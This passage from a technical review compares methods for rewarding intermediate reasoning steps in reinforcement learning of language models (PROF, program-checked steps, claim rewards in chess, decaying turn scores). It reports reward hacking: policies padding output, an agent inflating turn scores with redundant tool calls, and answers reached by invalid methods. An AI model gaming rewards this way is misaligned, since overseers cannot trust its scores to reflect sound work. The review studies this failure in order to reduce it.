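where the second term penalises solutions with a single step or with too many. It keeps the best-ranked correct rollouts and enough wrong ones to balance them, then runs GRPO with ordinary answer rewards. One version (POS) discards wrong rollouts at random, while the other (BOTH) also uses the step scores to choose among them. The policy still benefits from a high score, since only the rollouts that remain receive credit, but no step score can earn a reward for a wrong answer.

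The table compares PROF with plain GRPO and with adding the average step score to the reward. The figures are average accuracies over five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Adding | PROF, POS | PROF, BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores to the answer reward did worse than ignoring them on all three models. The policy's entropy fell almost to zero and its responses grew longer and more repetitive, as one would expect when padding can raise the reward. Filtering helped on all three models, though on Llama it helped only when wrong rollouts were discarded at random. Ye and colleagues suggest that random discarding works better when the scorer is less reliable. On the seven-billion-parameter model, PROF also kept most of its lead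 with a much smaller scorer.

The filter is better than chance at finding flawed positives, but not by much. Before training, Claude, as judge, rated 26.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct responses as flawed. Discarding the lowest-scoring half of the correct responses removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would have removed 50%. By these figures, about 18% of the remaining correct responses are still flawed, and about two-thirds of the discarded ones were sound.

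Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the models after training and found flaws in 8% of the GRPO model's correct answers and 6% of the PROF model's. The difference is small and comes from a single model judge. Ye and colleagues also report higher continuation values for the PROF model's steps, but an invalid step can have a high value too.

### Steps that a program can check

A checker that has the correct steps leaves the policy much less to exploit. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated word problems from graphs in which quantities, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos, depend on other quantities. Their checker compares every required quantity in the model's solution with the graph, checking both its value and what the model calculated it from. Extra steps don't raise the score $P$, which is the share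 of required quantities that the model got right.

They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, applied GRPO on problems with 11 to 14, and tested it on problems with 15 to 20. One family of rewards mixed the two signals,

$$\alpha R + (1-\alpha)P,$$

and a stricter version paid $R$ only if $P = 1$. Adding the step check raised single-attempt success on the harder problems by 4 to 5%. Among the mixtures, $\alpha = 0.2$, which puts most of the weight on the steps, gave the best balance. The gate also brought substantial gains. Success in this study requires both a right answer and correct steps, so unlike most of the results above, it shows directly that sound solutions became more common. But the model is tiny, and the checker needs a complete map of the solution, which ordinary problems with several valid derivations don't have.

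Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, check individual claims instead, in a method they call verifiable process supervision. They first teach the model to state its claims in a fixed format, so that a program can find them. The reward is then

$$R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ scores one kind of claim. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and shift towards the claims that the model currently gets wrong most often.

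Their main test is chess. After imitating 10,000 constructed analyses, the model names candidate moves, says whether each captures a piece or gives check, estimates the chance of winning and picks the best. The correct values for these steps come from the rules of chess and Stockfish, a strong chess engine. In the table, consistency is how often the model chooses the move it rated highest.

| Model and training | Best move found | Error in winning chances | Consistency |
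|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Then outcome rewards | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Then outcome and claim rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| Then outcome rewards | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| Then outcome and claim rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Rewards for the move alone more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis worse. The Llama model came to contradict its own ratings in almost 70% of positions. Rewards for claims prevented this without lowering accuracy, but they did not noticeably raise it either. The model could apparently choose a good move without relying on its written analysis, much like the puzzle-solving models of Yu and colleagues whose reasoning hardly affected their answers.

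The pattern was similar on GSM8K with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. Accuracy was 76.0% with outcome rewards alone and 76.3% with both outcome and claim rewards. With both, the share of correct arithmetic statements rose from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of responses whose final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning rose from 62.1% to 88.9%.

Even an exact check of a claim is weaker than a check of the argument. The statement "16/64 = 1/4" is true, so an arithmetic checker accepts it even if the model reached it by striking out the sixes. The checker also accepts "6 × 2 = 12" when the problem requires 6 + 2. Rewarding true claims removes false statements, but it leaves invalid methods in place when every statement the program can read is true. The graph checker catches more errors because it also compares what each quantity was calculated from.

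### Withdrawing the step reward

Many tasks have no complete map of the solution and involve no claims that a program can check. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn, and a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did any judging of the finished edit, which kept the two rewards more strictly separate than usual.

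With a fixed weight of 0.5, the turn scores at first improved the agent's use of its tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its results got worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried holding the weight at 0.5 until update 20, lowering it to zero by update 30 and training on outcomes alone for the last 20 updates.

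The schedule helped most on the longest task, where the agent took more than 60 turns on average to add sound and transitions to a rough edit.

| Training | Score on the longest task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.152 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.201 |
| With turn scores, fixed weight | 0.239 |
| With turn scores, decaying weight | 0.293 |

On the three shorter tasks, the fixed weight did worse than outcome rewards alone, and the decaying weight did better than outcome rewards on only one. The decaying weight's overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards. The size of the gain is uncertain because the validation set has only 26 examples of the longest task, but the result makes sense. When success depends on dozens of decisions, early guidance on each one can help the agent reach outcomes worth reinforcing, and the agent has less time to exploit a reward that soon disappears.

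Phasing out the step scores is a limited remedy for flawed reasoning. Once their weight is zero, a shortcut that happens to reach the right answer earns as much reward as it would have without them. Someone also has to choose when to withdraw the scores, and a good time for one task may be too late for another.

### Labels, computation and false alarms

Better step signals require more work than checking answers. ScalePRM's labels required about a million verifications by a 32-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning began, and its scorer then had to write an assessment of every rollout. PROF generates twice as many rollouts as it trains on, although Ye and colleagues found that it still outperformed GRPO when both used the same total compute. Verifiable process supervision takes little compute to run, but someone has to design the format, write the checks and find a source of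 correct values.

A learned gate also penalises solutions with more steps, because its scorer sometimes rejects valid ones. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently of each other. A sound solution with five steps then passes 90% of the time, and one with 20 steps only 67% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, these figures fall to 77% and 36%. The policy can reduce the number of steps by finding a shorter proof, merging several steps into one or leaving out the part that is hardest to justify.
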